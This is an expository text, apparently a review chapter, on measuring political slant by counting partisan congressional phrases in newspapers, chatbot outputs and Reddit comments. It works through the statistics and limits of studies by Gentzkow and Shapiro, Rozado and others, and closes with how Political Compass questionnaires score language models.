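If the two parties speak about the same amount, this ranking is nearly the same as a ranking by (R − D)² / (R + D). In 2005, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and Democrats said it 35 times, which gives 330² / 400 ≈ 272. Republicans said "estate tax" 46 times and Democrats said it 195 times, which gives about 92. A phrase that one Republican said once and no Democrat said gets 1, although a ranking by ratio would put it at the top.

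The choice of ranking measure matters even among the selected phrases. *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis* (Taddy, 2010) reports a ranking by relative frequency that puts "clean drinking water" and "Earth Day" among the top five Democratic phrases. The chi-squared ranking starts with "private accounts", "trade agreement" and "American people".

Party strategists are known to have promoted many of the selected phrases. In a 2005 memo, the Republican consultant Frank Luntz advised candidates to call President Bush's Social Security plan "personal accounts" and never "private accounts". The procedure classed "personal accounts" as strongly Republican and "private accounts" as strongly Democratic without using the memo as input. But the list also includes "Rosa Parks" on the Democratic side and "Grand Ole Opry" on the Republican side, which reflect what members talked about that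 year more than how they framed an issue.

### From phrases to a score

Let y_c be George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in 2004 in the district or state of member c. Let s_pc be phrase p's share of all the times that member c used any of the thousand phrases. For each phrase, Gentzkow and Shapiro fitted a straight line across the members:

s_pc = a_p + b_p·y_c + error.

Here a_p is the predicted share for a member whose constituency gave Bush no votes, and b_p is how much the predicted share changes as the constituency becomes more Republican. b_p is positive for Republican phrases and negative for Democratic ones.

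They then searched two newspaper archives for the same phrases and computed s_pn, phrase p's share of all the matches in newspaper n. A second regression, this time across the thousand phrases, relates s_pn − a_p to b_p. Its slope is the newspaper's score:

ŷ_n = Σ_p b_p(s_pn − a_p) / Σ_p b_p².

This is the value of y that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the thousand lines and the newspaper's actual shares.

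The average newspaper scored 0.47, meaning it used the phrases like a member of Congress whose constituents gave Bush 47 percent of the vote. When Gentzkow and Shapiro replaced Bush's vote share with adjusted ADA scores, the average newspaper scored 60.8, close to the average of Groseclose and Milyo's twenty outlets. The two averages are closer than one would expect from studies that counted different things in different outlets, and some of the agreement may be luck.

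Taddy showed that the index is equivalent to the first step of partial least squares, a standard technique that weights each phrase by its own relationship with ideology, regardless of the other phrases. Overlapping phrases therefore count several times. The Republican list includes "natural gas", "supply of natural gas" and "price of natural gas", so a single story can move a newspaper in a gas-producing county to the right three times. Taddy's free statistics package includes the phrase counts for 529 members of Congress, so anyone can recompute the lines.

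### "Death tax" and "estate tax"

Conservative opponents of the federal tax on inheritances coined "death tax", and Republican leaders trained members to use it. The example below builds an index from only two phrases, "death tax" and "estate tax". It sets Democrats at 0 and Republicans at 1, and uses party totals instead of regressions across individual members.

| Source | Uses in 2005 | "Death tax" as a share of both phrases | Score |
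|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans in Congress | 365 "death tax", 46 "estate tax" | 0.888 | 1 |
| Democrats in Congress | 35 "death tax", 195 "estate tax" | 0.152 | 0 |
| Washington Times | 1.3 "estate tax" for each "death tax" | 0.435 | 0.38 |
| Washington Post | 13.7 "estate tax" for each "death tax" | 0.068 | −0.11 |
| A source that never says "death tax" | only "estate tax" | 0 | −0.21 |

For "death tax", a is the Democratic share, 0.152, and b is the difference between the parties, 0.888 − 0.152 = 0.736. For "estate tax", a is 0.848 and b is −0.736. Since the two shares always add up to one, both phrases imply the same score, and the formula reduces to

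ŷ = (share of "death tax" − 0.152) / 0.736.

The Post therefore scores (0.068 − 0.152) / 0.736 ≈ −0.11, and the Times scores (0.435 − 0.152) / 0.736 ≈ 0.38.

The order of the two newspapers matches their reputations, but their positions are odd. The Times, a conservative paper, scores closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. The Post scores to the left of the Democrats, because even they said "death tax" in about 15 percent of cases. "Estate tax" is also the tax's legal name, so a writer with no interest in politics who always used it would score −0.21. The real index includes 998 other phrases, which reduces the effect of such quirks.

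"Death tax" is also unusual in how often it appears in opinion pieces. Gentzkow and Shapiro wanted to measure news reports that each paper had produced itself, so they excluded articles with words such as "editorial", "op-ed" or "associated press" in the headline or author field. They then checked the matches for seven phrases by hand. About 71 percent were independently produced news and 22 percent were clearly or possibly opinion, with letters and wire stories making up most of the rest. For "death tax", 51 percent were clearly or possibly opinion. It also appeared inside a quotation 36 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the seven phrases together, and the method counts quoted uses the same as a reporter's own.

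Gentzkow and Shapiro checked the top 50 phrases in ten newspapers and found that direct quotations from members of Congress made up only 0.3 percent of the matches. Quotations might have caused a more serious problem if newspapers in Republican areas had simply quoted their Republican representatives more.

### How much of a score is noise

Gentzkow and Shapiro also applied the formula to members of Congress, whose ideology they already knew. The members' scores correlated with Bush's vote share at 0.61. The square of 0.61 is 0.37, so ideology accounts for 37 percent of the variation in these scores and noise for the other 63 percent. If the proportions are the same for newspapers, noise also accounts for 63 percent of the variation in their measured slant.

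The true figure for newspapers could be higher, because Gentzkow and Shapiro chose the phrases, fitted the lines and tested the scores on the same members of Congress. This makes the scores look more accurate than they would be for new speakers. The figure could also be lower, because a newspaper provides much more text than a member of Congress does. The average newspaper used the phrases over 13,000 times in 2005. All members together said "death tax" 400 times, less than once each on average.

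Data on newspaper circulation suggest that 63 percent is about right. Random error in a measure makes its estimated effect too small. With 63 percent noise, the estimate would be 0.37 times the true effect, so removing the noise should multiply it by 1 / 0.37, or about 2.7. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated how strongly readers in Republican zip codes prefer right-leaning newspapers, then repeated the estimate using only the part of each paper's slant predicted by the vote in its home market. This part should be free of random error in the phrase counts. The estimated effect became 2.6 times as large, close to the expected 2.7, but the second estimate is so imprecise that the true ratio could be from about 1 to about 4.

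This much noise makes comparisons between two newspapers unreliable. The scores have a standard deviation of about 0.04 across newspapers, so if 63 percent of the variance is noise, the noise alone has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Two newspapers with the same true slant would then get scores at least 0.04 apart more than a third of the time. Averages are much more reliable, because if the errors are independent, the noise in the mean score of a hundred newspapers is a tenth as large as in a single newspaper's score.

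As an outside check, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the index with ratings from Mondo Times, a website whose users rated newspapers from liberal to conservative. Among newspapers with at least two ratings and 25,000 phrase matches, the correlation was 0.40. Even a perfect rating would only reach a correlation of about 0.61, because the index is 63 percent noise. The ratings were also far from perfect, since most papers had only a few ratings and users judged the editorial pages as well as the news. The result is good evidence that the index measures something political, but when the index and the raters disagree about a particular newspaper, it can't show which is wrong.

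### The Chicago Defender

Gentzkow and Shapiro left one newspaper, the historically Black Chicago Defender, out of their analysis because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the mean. With a standard deviation of about 0.04, its score would be more than 0.5 below the mean of 0.47, which corresponds to a district where Bush won a negative share of the vote.

A large share of the Defender's matches came from one phrase, "African American", which strongly predicts liberal ideology in Congress. The formula uses each phrase's share of a newspaper's total matches, which averages 0.001 across a thousand phrases. If one phrase made up a third of the matches, for example, it could outweigh the other 999 together.

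The Defender often prints "African American" because it covers Black Chicago, and it would do so whatever its views on taxes or the war in Iraq. Among members of Congress, the phrase indicates ideology because Democrats talk about African Americans more than Republicans do. The lines fitted to members of Congress therefore give the wrong estimate of the newspaper's slant, and counting more articles doesn't correct it.

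Dropping a single outlier from a study of more than 400 newspapers is reasonable, but the same error probably affects other papers to a smaller degree. Newspapers in cities with many Black residents are likely to print "African American" more often. Black Americans mostly vote Democratic, so this would make newspapers with Democratic readers look further left than they are. Some of the relationship between readers' politics and measured slant may therefore come from local events rather than how newspapers report them. Gentzkow and Shapiro's main estimates allow for errors that all newspapers in a state share, but this error can differ between cities in the same state.

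### When chance looks like partisanship

Phrase counts also have a statistical problem, which Gentzkow and colleagues analysed in their study of congressional speech since 1873. Their data contain 508,352 different two-word phrases. In any one session of Congress, members say many of these only a few times, so some will come mostly from Republicans and others mostly from Democrats by chance. A method that uses the raw counts treats these chance differences as partisan language.

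Gentzkow and colleagues define partisanship as how well one can guess a speaker's party from a single phrase. Let q_jR and q_jD be the probabilities that a Republican and a Democrat choose phrase j. An observer who starts out thinking that both parties are equally likely, and then hears phrase j, should believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability

ρ_j = q_jR / (q_jR + q_jD).

Partisanship is the probability that this observer assigns, on average, to the speaker's true party:

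π = ½ Σ_j q_jR·ρ_j + ½ Σ_j q_jD·(1 − ρ_j).

If the parties speak identically, π is 0.5. If they have no phrases in common, it is 1.

Estimating π by putting the observed shares into the formula produces finite-sample bias, an error that depends on how much text there is for each phrase. Suppose that the parties use each phrase at the same rate and speak equally much, so that the true value is ½, and that members say each phrase m times in total. The estimate will then average about ½ + 1/(2m). If members say each phrase only once, only one party uses each phrase and the estimate is 1, the highest possible value. The average is about 0.75 with two uses per phrase, 0.55 with ten, and 0.505 with a hundred.

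To measure the bias, Gentzkow and colleagues assigned party labels to the speakers at random and reran the analysis. With random labels, an unbiased method should give about 0.5 for every session of Congress. The obvious estimate was far higher, and it rose and fell over the decades in much the same way as it did with the real labels. Most of the apparent historical change in partisan language was therefore an artefact of how much members had spoken. Even after the researchers discarded the rarest 99 percent of phrases, the bias was still substantial and still changed over time.

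They corrected for this in two ways. The leave-out estimator judges each speaker's phrases using only what everyone else said:

π̂ = ½ × (average over Republicans i of Σ_j q_ij·ρ_j,−i) + ½ × (average over Democrats i of Σ_j q_ij·(1 − ρ_j,−i)).

Here q_ij is phrase j's share of speaker i's own speech, and ρ_j,−i is the value of ρ_j computed without speaker i. Suppose only two members say a phrase, once each, and party makes no difference. Each member's party then predicts the other's correctly half the time, so the estimate is 0.5, as it should be. Phrases with only one speaker drop out. The leave-out estimator is simple, but it can't adjust for other differences between speakers, such as their home region.

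The penalised estimator can. It uses a formula like Groseclose and Milyo's, in which the appeal of phrase j to a speaker is

α_j + γ_j·x + φ_j (the last term for Republicans only).

In this formula α_j is the phrase's general popularity, x describes the speaker's state, region, gender, chamber and whether their party holds the majority, and φ_j is the effect of being a Republican. A computer finds the values that maximize the fit to the counts minus a penalty proportional to the size of φ_j. For "death tax", a large φ_j improves the fit by much more than the penalty. For a phrase that Republicans said twice and Democrats never did, the improvement would be smaller than the penalty, so the estimate stays at or near zero.

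Both estimators stay close to 0.5 throughout when party labels are assigned at random. With the real labels, they give a very different history from the uncorrected estimate, which suggested that language had been much more partisan in the past and that the recent rise was small. An index that Jensen and colleagues published in 2012 led to a similar conclusion, and it too showed party differences when the labels were random. The corrected series is low and nearly flat until the early 1990s, then climbs steeply. The percentages given earlier for guessing a speaker's party come from this series.

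Gentzkow and colleagues also used four-fifths of the speakers to estimate which phrases were partisan, then tested the result on the remaining fifth. The corrected estimates performed well in this test, while the uncorrected one had greatly overstated how well it could identify a new speaker's party. In simulations, the leave-out estimator was slightly too high and the penalised one too low, so the true value is probably between them.

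The 2010 newspaper index is less exposed to this bias, because the chi-squared statistic and the headline filter both favour common phrases. But it selects its phrases from the same speeches it later uses to test them. One could find out how much of the 0.61 correlation is due to chance by shuffling the members' party labels and vote shares together and repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of phrases.

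### Phrases that change sides

Even a real partisan lean may change over time. Gentzkow and colleagues estimate that Republicans said "minimum wage" about twice as often as Democrats in 1987–88, but by 2005 it was one of the most Democratic phrases. Democrats used "American people" more in 2007–08, and Republicans used it much more in 2015–16. Scoring recent text with the 2005 list will therefore count some phrases for the wrong party.

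A phrase can also lean left in one subject and right in another. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, dealt with this problem when they tried to predict economists' politics from their academic articles. They collected 20,029 papers by 2,471 economists whose leanings they could infer from campaign donations or signed petitions. Without adjustment for subject, the most left-leaning phrases included "child care" and "labor market", and the most right-leaning included "public choice" and "stock return". These phrases mostly reflect an economist's field.

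Jelveh and colleagues let a phrase's political meaning vary by topic. They estimated the probability that each paper belonged to each topic and weighted its phrase counts by those probabilities. Within each topic, they selected phrases with the same chi-squared formula as Gentzkow and Shapiro, then trained a model to estimate the probability that an author leans right. An author's score is the average of these probabilities, weighted by how much the author writes on each topic. For example, an economist with a probability of 0.8 in labour economics and 0.4 in macroeconomics, who does three-quarters of their writing on labour and the rest on macroeconomics, scores 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7.

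The political meaning of phrases varied widely between topics. "Transaction cost" was the most right-leaning two-word phrase in research on labour discrimination and the most left-leaning one in research on macroeconomic policy. Of the 15,672 phrases that passed the filter in more than one topic, 32.3 percent leaned left in one and right in another. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since dividing the papers into topics leaves less text for measuring each phrase.

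Adjusting for topic improved the predictions only modestly. Given one left-leaning and one right-leaning economist who were not in its training data, the model ranked them correctly 69.0 percent of the time without the adjustment and 71.8 percent of the time when it adjusted for 19 broad fields. With 99 narrower fields, accuracy fell to 69.8 percent, perhaps because each field then had too little text.

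The same adjustment might have helped with the Chicago Defender. If Republicans and Democrats use "African American" about equally often when they discuss civil rights, the phrase would carry little weight in articles on that subject, however many of them the Defender printed. But the adjustment requires sorting articles by topic, and Gentzkow and Shapiro's archive searches gave them only the number of articles containing each phrase.

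## Counting partisan phrases in language model text

Researchers can use phrase lists from Congress to score a chatbot's writing in much the same way as a newspaper's. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) scored 28 language models and found that all 20 chatbots among them wrote more like Democratic than Republican members of Congress. The result holds across companies, but part of it may come from his prompts and chatbots' formal English, which shares many phrases with Democratic speech.

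### The models, the phrases and the prompts

Rozado published the study in January 2025 through the Manhattan Institute, a conservative policy institute. As far as he knew, nobody had applied the method to AI systems before. He tested six base models and 20 conversational models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Grok. He also included two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which had extra training on politically one-sided text. If the method works, these two should score on opposite sides.

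Rozado removed common words from the Congressional Record from 2010 to 2022 and counted every two-word phrase. He ranked the phrases with Gentzkow and Shapiro's chi-squared formula and kept the 1,000 most partisan for each party. The Democratic list includes "affordable care", "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights". The Republican list includes "balanced budget", "southern border", "illegal immigrants" and "job creators".

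Rozado also needed to remove phrases that hardly anyone uses outside Congress, which Gentzkow and Shapiro had done with newspaper headlines. He sampled 5,000 New York Times articles a year for the same period and kept only phrases that were among the 200,000 most common in them, excluding the top 100, such as "New York". Relying on one newspaper is a weakness because it could remove Republican phrases that the Times avoids. The cutoff is loose, so this probably affects few phrases, but repeating the filter with a conservative newspaper would be an easy check.

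Each model then answered 30 prompts on each of 27 policy topics, such as immigration, housing and voting rights. One prompt template asked the model to discuss how the United States could refine its policies on the topic. Each model also answered 15 prompts about each of 290 public figures, including presidents, senators, judges, journalists and foreign leaders. Each score is therefore based on 810 texts about policy and 4,350 texts (84 percent) about people.

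### Measuring the distance between two vocabularies

Gentzkow and Shapiro fitted a line for each phrase across individual members of Congress. Rozado compared each model's whole mix of phrases with each party's, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of proportions differ.

The divergence builds on entropy, which measures how hard it is to predict the next phrase from a source. If p_i is phrase i's share of all the matches in a text, the entropy is

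H(p) = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i.

A source that only ever uses one phrase has an entropy of 0, and a source that uses two phrases equally often has an entropy of 1 bit. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2015), in *Similarity of symbol frequency distributions with heavy tails*, give the divergence between two sources p and q as

D(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q).

The first term is the entropy of an equal mixture of the two sources. If the sources use the phrases in the same proportions, mixing them changes nothing and D is 0. *Generalized Word Shift Graphs* (2020) explains that D is 1 if they have no phrases in common. In general, D is the average amount of information that one randomly drawn phrase gives about which source it came from.

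Rozado's score for a model is

score = D(model, Democrats) − D(model, Republicans).

A negative score means that the model's mix of phrases is closer to the Democrats'.

The two tax phrases from the previous section show how this works. In 2005, "death tax" made up 0.152 of the Democrats' uses of the two phrases and 0.888 of the Republicans'. Consider a model that only says "estate tax". Its own entropy is 0. Mixed equally with the Democrats, it gives shares of 0.076 and 0.924, which have an entropy of 0.388. The Democrats' own entropy is 0.615, so

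D(model, Democrats) = 0.388 − ½ × 0.615 ≈ 0.08.

The mixture with the Republicans has an entropy of 0.991, and the Republicans' own entropy is 0.506, so

D(model, Republicans) = 0.991 − ½ × 0.506 ≈ 0.74.

The model's score is therefore about −0.66. The table gives the same calculation for the other sources.

| Source | Share of "death tax" | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans | Score |
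|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans in Congress | 0.888 | 0.44 | 0 | +0.44 |
| Washington Times | 0.435 | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.11 |
| Democrats in Congress | 0.152 | 0 | 0.44 | −0.44 |
| Washington Post | 0.068 | 0.01 | 0.57 | −0.55 |
| A model that only says "estate tax" | 0 | 0.08 | 0.74 | −0.66 |

The order is the same as with Gentzkow and Shapiro's formula, and a writer who says only "estate tax" again scores further left than the Democrats.

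### What the phrase counts showed

All twenty conversational models had negative scores. The base models leaned the same way, but much less. LeftwingGPT used far more Democratic phrases than Republican ones, while RightwingGPT used only slightly more Republican ones.

The two slanted models show that the score responds to political training, but RightwingGPT's score is weak. Rozado suggests that LeftwingGPT may be more extreme, or that Republicans in Congress may use less common language. "Health insurance" and "domestic violence" are more common in everyday conversation than "balanced budget" or "southern border". He calls this second explanation speculative, since it is hard to establish what everyday language is. If it is right, some of every model's negative score comes from writing ordinary English, so zero on this scale isn't neutral.

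Rozado also tested the method on a million articles that 48 news outlets published between 2017 and 2023. He scored each outlet separately for each year, and the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with ratings from AllSides, a company that sorts outlets into five groups from left to right. This is strong evidence that the method can distinguish left-leaning outlets from right-leaning ones, although scores for the same outlet in different years are not independent. The correlation doesn't show whether the zero point is correct, because adding the same amount to every score would leave the correlation unchanged. The test also used news articles, while Rozado's prompts mostly asked for other kinds of text.

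### The other three measures and the ranking

Rozado measured the models in three other ways. He had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, label each policy recommendation as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. It labelled most recommendations from every conversational model as left-leaning. GPT-4o mini also rated how positively each text about a public figure described that person. Conversational models generally wrote more positively about figures on the left, and their tone towards figures on the right varied more. He also gave each model three online political quizzes, ten times each. On average, the conversational models scored left of centre on both economic and social questions.

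Base models scored near the centre on the quizzes but slightly left of centre on the other three measures. Rozado points out that base models often answer quiz questions incoherently, even after he showed them examples of neutral questions and answers. Random answers tend to average near the centre, so a centrist quiz result may only mean that the answers were incoherent. The text measures partly avoid this problem because a base model can continue a text without picking an answer. But incoherent text is also noisy, so the mild lean is weak evidence about what base models learn from their training data.

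Rozado combined the four measures by rescaling each one to have the same average and spread across models, then taking the mean. Google's Gemma 1.1 2B scored as the least slanted conversational model, followed by xAI's Grok Beta. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked 6th and GPT-4o 17th, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash were last. All six base models scored as less slanted than any conversational model.

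Three of the four measures use the same set of texts, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The ranking is also fragile, and Rozado acknowledges that a different mix of methods might change it. The smaller of the two Gemma 1.1 models ranks 1st, or least slanted, while the larger ranks 16th. Llama 2's three sizes rank 4th, 9th and 11th, and the smallest is again the least slanted. The ranking doesn't show whether smaller models lean less or write less coherently and so produce weaker scores, as Rozado suspects of the base models.

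All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Tests of newer chatbots have mostly used other methods. The Washington Post, for example, put political questions to six chatbots, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that most leaned left, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared biographies of American politicians in Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's language model, with Wikipedia's biographies of the same people. They found that phrases typical of Republicans in Congress were more frequent in Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans than in Wikipedia's, but found no clear difference in biographies of Democrats.

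Their main measure was a program that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. Its scores were higher for articles about politicians with more conservative voting records, and in November 2026 this slope was about twice as steep in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia. Grokipedia's slant relative to Wikipedia therefore depends on whom the article is about, and an average over many people could hide that variation. Rozado's phrase scores could hide similar variation, because he pooled each model's texts about public figures into one score.

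### Can sparse counts distort the score?

Chance differences can inflate the divergence, just as they can make rare phrases look partisan. Gerlach and colleagues show that two samples from the same source will almost always have a divergence above zero, because their proportions differ by chance. For word counts, this error shrinks more slowly than usual as the samples grow, because most words are rare.

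Rozado's score subtracts one divergence from another, so much of this error should cancel. An invented example shows how much. Suppose there are 2,000 phrases. Democrats use half of them three times as often as Republicans do, and the reverse is true of the other half. Within each half, all phrases are equally common. A model uses the phrases in exactly the same proportions as Democrats do, but the researcher sees only a limited number of matches. On average, the results would be about as follows.

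| Matches in the model's text | Distance from Democrats | Distance from Republicans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.23 | −0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.54 | −0.16 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.89 | −0.05 |

With 1,000 matches, both distances are badly wrong, but the score is only slightly too small. With 100 matches, the model has used at most 100 of the 2,000 phrases, so it looks very different from both parties and the score falls close to zero. Sparse counts therefore hide a real lean in this example, though they don't create a false one on average.

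If each of a model's 5,160 texts contained two listed phrases, the model would have about 10,000 matches, and this error would be negligible. Models with far fewer matches would look more moderate than they are. This could especially affect base models, if their rambling text rarely contains phrases about policy. A researcher could check for this effect by drawing the same number of matches from every model before computing the scores.

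### A phrase index on Reddit

In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) used a phrase index to study how ChatGPT changed the way people argue online. They collected about 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. Their phrase list came from the 2021 Congressional Record, so it includes recent phrases such as "American rescue plan" for Democrats and "voter ID laws" for Republicans. They scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative), with 0 as neutral.

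The researchers sorted commenters into liberal, neutral and conservative groups by the average score of their comments between June and November 2021. They then measured how each group's comments changed after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, and subtracted the change at the same time of year in 2021. By this estimate, liberal commenters' comments moved 0.0030 to the left and conservative commenters' comments moved 0.0026 to the right.

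Wang and colleagues consider this a substantial change, because it would move a typical comment by a liberal or a conservative into the most extreme 30 percent for that group. But at least half of all comments score exactly zero, presumably because they contain few or no listed phrases, and even a tiny shift would move a comment past most of those tied at zero. The shift is less than a tenth of the standard deviation, which is 0.035.

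The comparison with the previous year is a more serious problem. The estimates can be separated into the change in each winter.

| Authors | Change in winter 2021–22 | Change in winter 2022–23 | Estimated effect of ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All liberal authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| All conservative authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Less active liberal authors | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
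| Less active conservative authors | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |

Almost nothing changed in the winter when ChatGPT came out. Nearly all of the estimated effect comes from the winter before, when both groups moved towards the centre.

The way the authors were sorted probably explains this. Someone who happened to write "gas prices" in October 2021 counted as a conservative. That comment also counted towards the conservative average for autumn 2021, the baseline for the earlier winter. In later months the same person might not use any listed phrase and would score zero, which looks like a move to the centre. By autumn 2022 this effect had worn off. It should be strongest for people who comment rarely, since their group can depend on a single phrase. The estimates for less active authors are about four times as large as those for active ones, which fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues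 think this pattern shows that less active authors relied more on ChatGPT. Sorting authors by comments from before both autumns would help to show which explanation is right.

It is also unclear how well the index measures the politics of a single comment. Wang and colleagues compared it with seven machine-learning classifiers and found correlations from about 0.001 to about 0.03, which they describe as positive but modest. The low correlations are partly unavoidable, because the median comment by a liberal or conservative author has only 21 words, and a comment without a listed phrase contains nothing the index can measure. Averaging over many comments by the same author would give a fairer test. Wang and colleagues could also repeat the main analysis with the classifiers' scores, which they already have.

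They also report that replies written with AI help moved towards the politics of the post they answered, and suggest that chatbots tend to agree with what they read. To find these replies, they used a detector that OpenAI built for text from GPT-2, an older model. It gave the average comment only a 29 percent chance of being human, although nine of the sample's twelve months came before ChatGPT existed. The comments it flagged were also longer, so they had more room for listed phrases. A long reply to a post about voter ID laws will probably repeat that phrase whether or not it agrees with the post.

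### Why a chatbot is not a newspaper

Gentzkow and Shapiro tried to count phrases only in news reports, whereas Rozado's policy prompts asked for advice. A request to refine a policy invites proposals for what the government could do, and these may sound more like the party that favours new programmes. It would be fairer to compare the models' answers with other policy advice. Scoring reports from the Heritage Foundation and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, for example, could show whether the measure separates left from right in policy advice and where typical advice falls.

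The prompts also introduce partisan phrases into the answers. "Voting rights" was one of Rozado's 27 topics and is also on his Democratic list. A model can hardly discuss voting rights without using the phrase, and each use moves its score to the left. A topic called "religious freedom" would have the opposite effect, because that phrase is on the Republican list. Texts about people have the same problem. Any summary of Barack Obama's career is likely to mention the Affordable Care Act, which contains the Democratic phrase "affordable care".

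A phrase count also doesn't show whether the writer agrees with the phrase. An article calling for the repeal of the Affordable Care Act may name the law as often as one defending it. More advanced tools still have this problem. Koch and Posztos say their classifier can't tell whether a sentence takes a politician's side or only describes the politician's position. Newspapers also quote and reject phrases, but chatbots may do so more systematically if they routinely describe both sides of a dispute. Their answers would then contain phrases from both lists, and the balance would depend partly on the usual names for each side's position.

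A partisan phrase in a prompt can change a model's argument as well as its vocabulary. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The models' positions shifted towards the side that uses the term, in both multiple-choice answers and free text.

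Chatbots also tend to write in the formal style of official documents and reference works. They are likely to write "estate tax" by default and "death tax" mainly when discussing the slogan. If standard terms are more often Democratic phrases than Republican ones, this habit alone will make every chatbot look left-leaning. RightwingGPT's weak score fits this explanation, since a model can argue for conservative policies in formal English. The score could also be weak because training changed RightwingGPT less than LeftwingGPT. Having people rate the arguments in both models' texts without seeing the phrase scores would help decide between these explanations.

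Phrase lists also go out of date. Rozado's covers thirteen years of speeches, long enough for some phrases to shift from one party to the other. The Grokipedia study used phrases from Congresses that sat between 1995 and 2017 to score text from 2026. A list from a single year is more current but depends more on that year's events. "Afghan security forces" and "gas prices" were Republican phrases in 2021, when a Democratic president was withdrawing troops from Afghanistan and petrol prices were rising. Democrats may well talk more about petrol prices when a Republican is president. Researchers comparing old and new models should score both with the same lists, ideally one from each period, because otherwise they could mistake a change in how Congress talks for a change in the models.

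### Separating topics from wording

A phrase score combines what a text is about with how it is worded. Suppose that when members of either party discuss health care, 80 percent of their listed phrases are Democratic ones, and that the figure is 30 percent when they discuss federal spending. A model that does exactly the same has no slant in its wording. But if three-quarters of its matches come from answers about health care, Democratic phrases will make up

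0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 30 = 67.5 percent

of its total. If only a quarter do, the figure will be 42.5 percent. The researcher's choice of prompts has changed the result by 25 points.

In *Analyzing Polarization in Social Media*, Demszky, Garg and colleagues (2019) developed a way to measure topic choice and wording separately. They sorted 4.4 million tweets about 21 mass shootings into eight topics, such as laws and policy, the shooter's identity, and solidarity with the victims. To measure topic choice, they replaced each tweet with the name of its topic and calculated how well the topic alone predicted the author's party. To measure wording, they calculated how well phrases predicted party among tweets on the same topic, then averaged across topics. Both calculations used the leave-out estimator from the previous section, which corrects for chance differences. For most of the shootings, wording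 predicted an author's party better than topic did.

The choice of topics can make a television station look neutral. Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) found in *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* that ABC, CBS and NBC were close to neutral overall. These stations were less partisan than the cable channels on every topic, but they also spent about 75 percent of their airtime on the two categories that were least partisan on all the stations: crime, and a mixed category that includes weather and sports.

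To measure a chatbot's topic selection, a researcher has to leave the topic open, for example by asking for a newspaper column on any issue before Congress. The researcher would then sort many such columns by topic and compare the mix with what Democratic and Republican members talk about. Rozado's formula would still work, with topics in place of phrases. This kind of slant matters most when a model selects what to cover, as in a daily news summary.

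To measure wording, the researcher has to hold the topic fixed. The prompts should describe the topic in words on neither party's list, such as "the federal tax on inheritances". The researcher would then use congressional speeches to select partisan phrases within each topic, as Jelveh and colleagues did with economists' papers. The model's average score would give every topic equal weight.

The result depends on how broadly the researcher defines a topic. If gun policy is one topic, a model that writes about shootings instead of the right to own guns will seem to differ in wording, when in fact it covers a different part of the subject. Narrower topics reduce this problem but make the counts sparse again. Rozado published his prompts and all the models' responses, so other researchers could try several definitions on his 810 policy texts per model without running the models again.

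## Political questionnaires and simulated votes

Researchers can infer a model's lean from the phrases it uses, or they can ask for its position directly with a questionnaire, usually by listing a few answers and telling the model to pick one. Most conversational models score left of centre on questionnaires too, but the size of the lean depends on how the researcher words the request and whether the model may decline to choose. In some recent studies, researchers instead ask models to vote on real bills, which lets them place the models on the same scale as politicians.

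### How an answer becomes a coordinate

Researchers have often used the Political Compass Test, an online quiz with 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one economic (left to right) and one social (libertarian to authoritarian).

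The website keeps its scoring key secret, but Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reconstructed it in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They submitted 372 sets of random answers, recorded the resulting coordinates and worked out how much each answer contributed. Eighteen propositions affect only the economic score, 43 affect only the social score, and one affects neither. Moving from one extreme answer to the other changes the economic score by 1.11 points on average for an economic proposition, and the social score by 0.47 points for a social one.

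Take an invented proposition, "The government should own the railways", and an invented model.

| Answer | Economic points | Probability that the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | +0.6 | 10% |
| Disagree | +0.2 | 20% |
| Agree | −0.2 | 50% |
| Strongly agree | −0.6 | 20% |

The economic coordinate is the sum of such points over all the economic propositions. If the researcher switches off the randomness in the model's output, the model always gives its most probable answer, which is worth −0.2. If the researcher runs the test many times with the randomness on, the average is

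0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12.

If all eighteen economic propositions worked like this, the same model would score −3.6 by the first method and about −2.2 by the second.

The scoring key assigns no value to a refusal. The researcher can drop the proposition, ask again more forcefully, or count the refusal as a midpoint answer, which adds nothing to the score. Under the midpoint method, a model that refuses every question lands exactly in the centre. A model that answers at random also averages zero, although a single random run typically lands about two points from the centre on the economic scale. Debevc and colleagues therefore warn that a score near zero may mean only that a model hardly responds to the content of the questions, and they suspect that this is true of the smallest models they tested.

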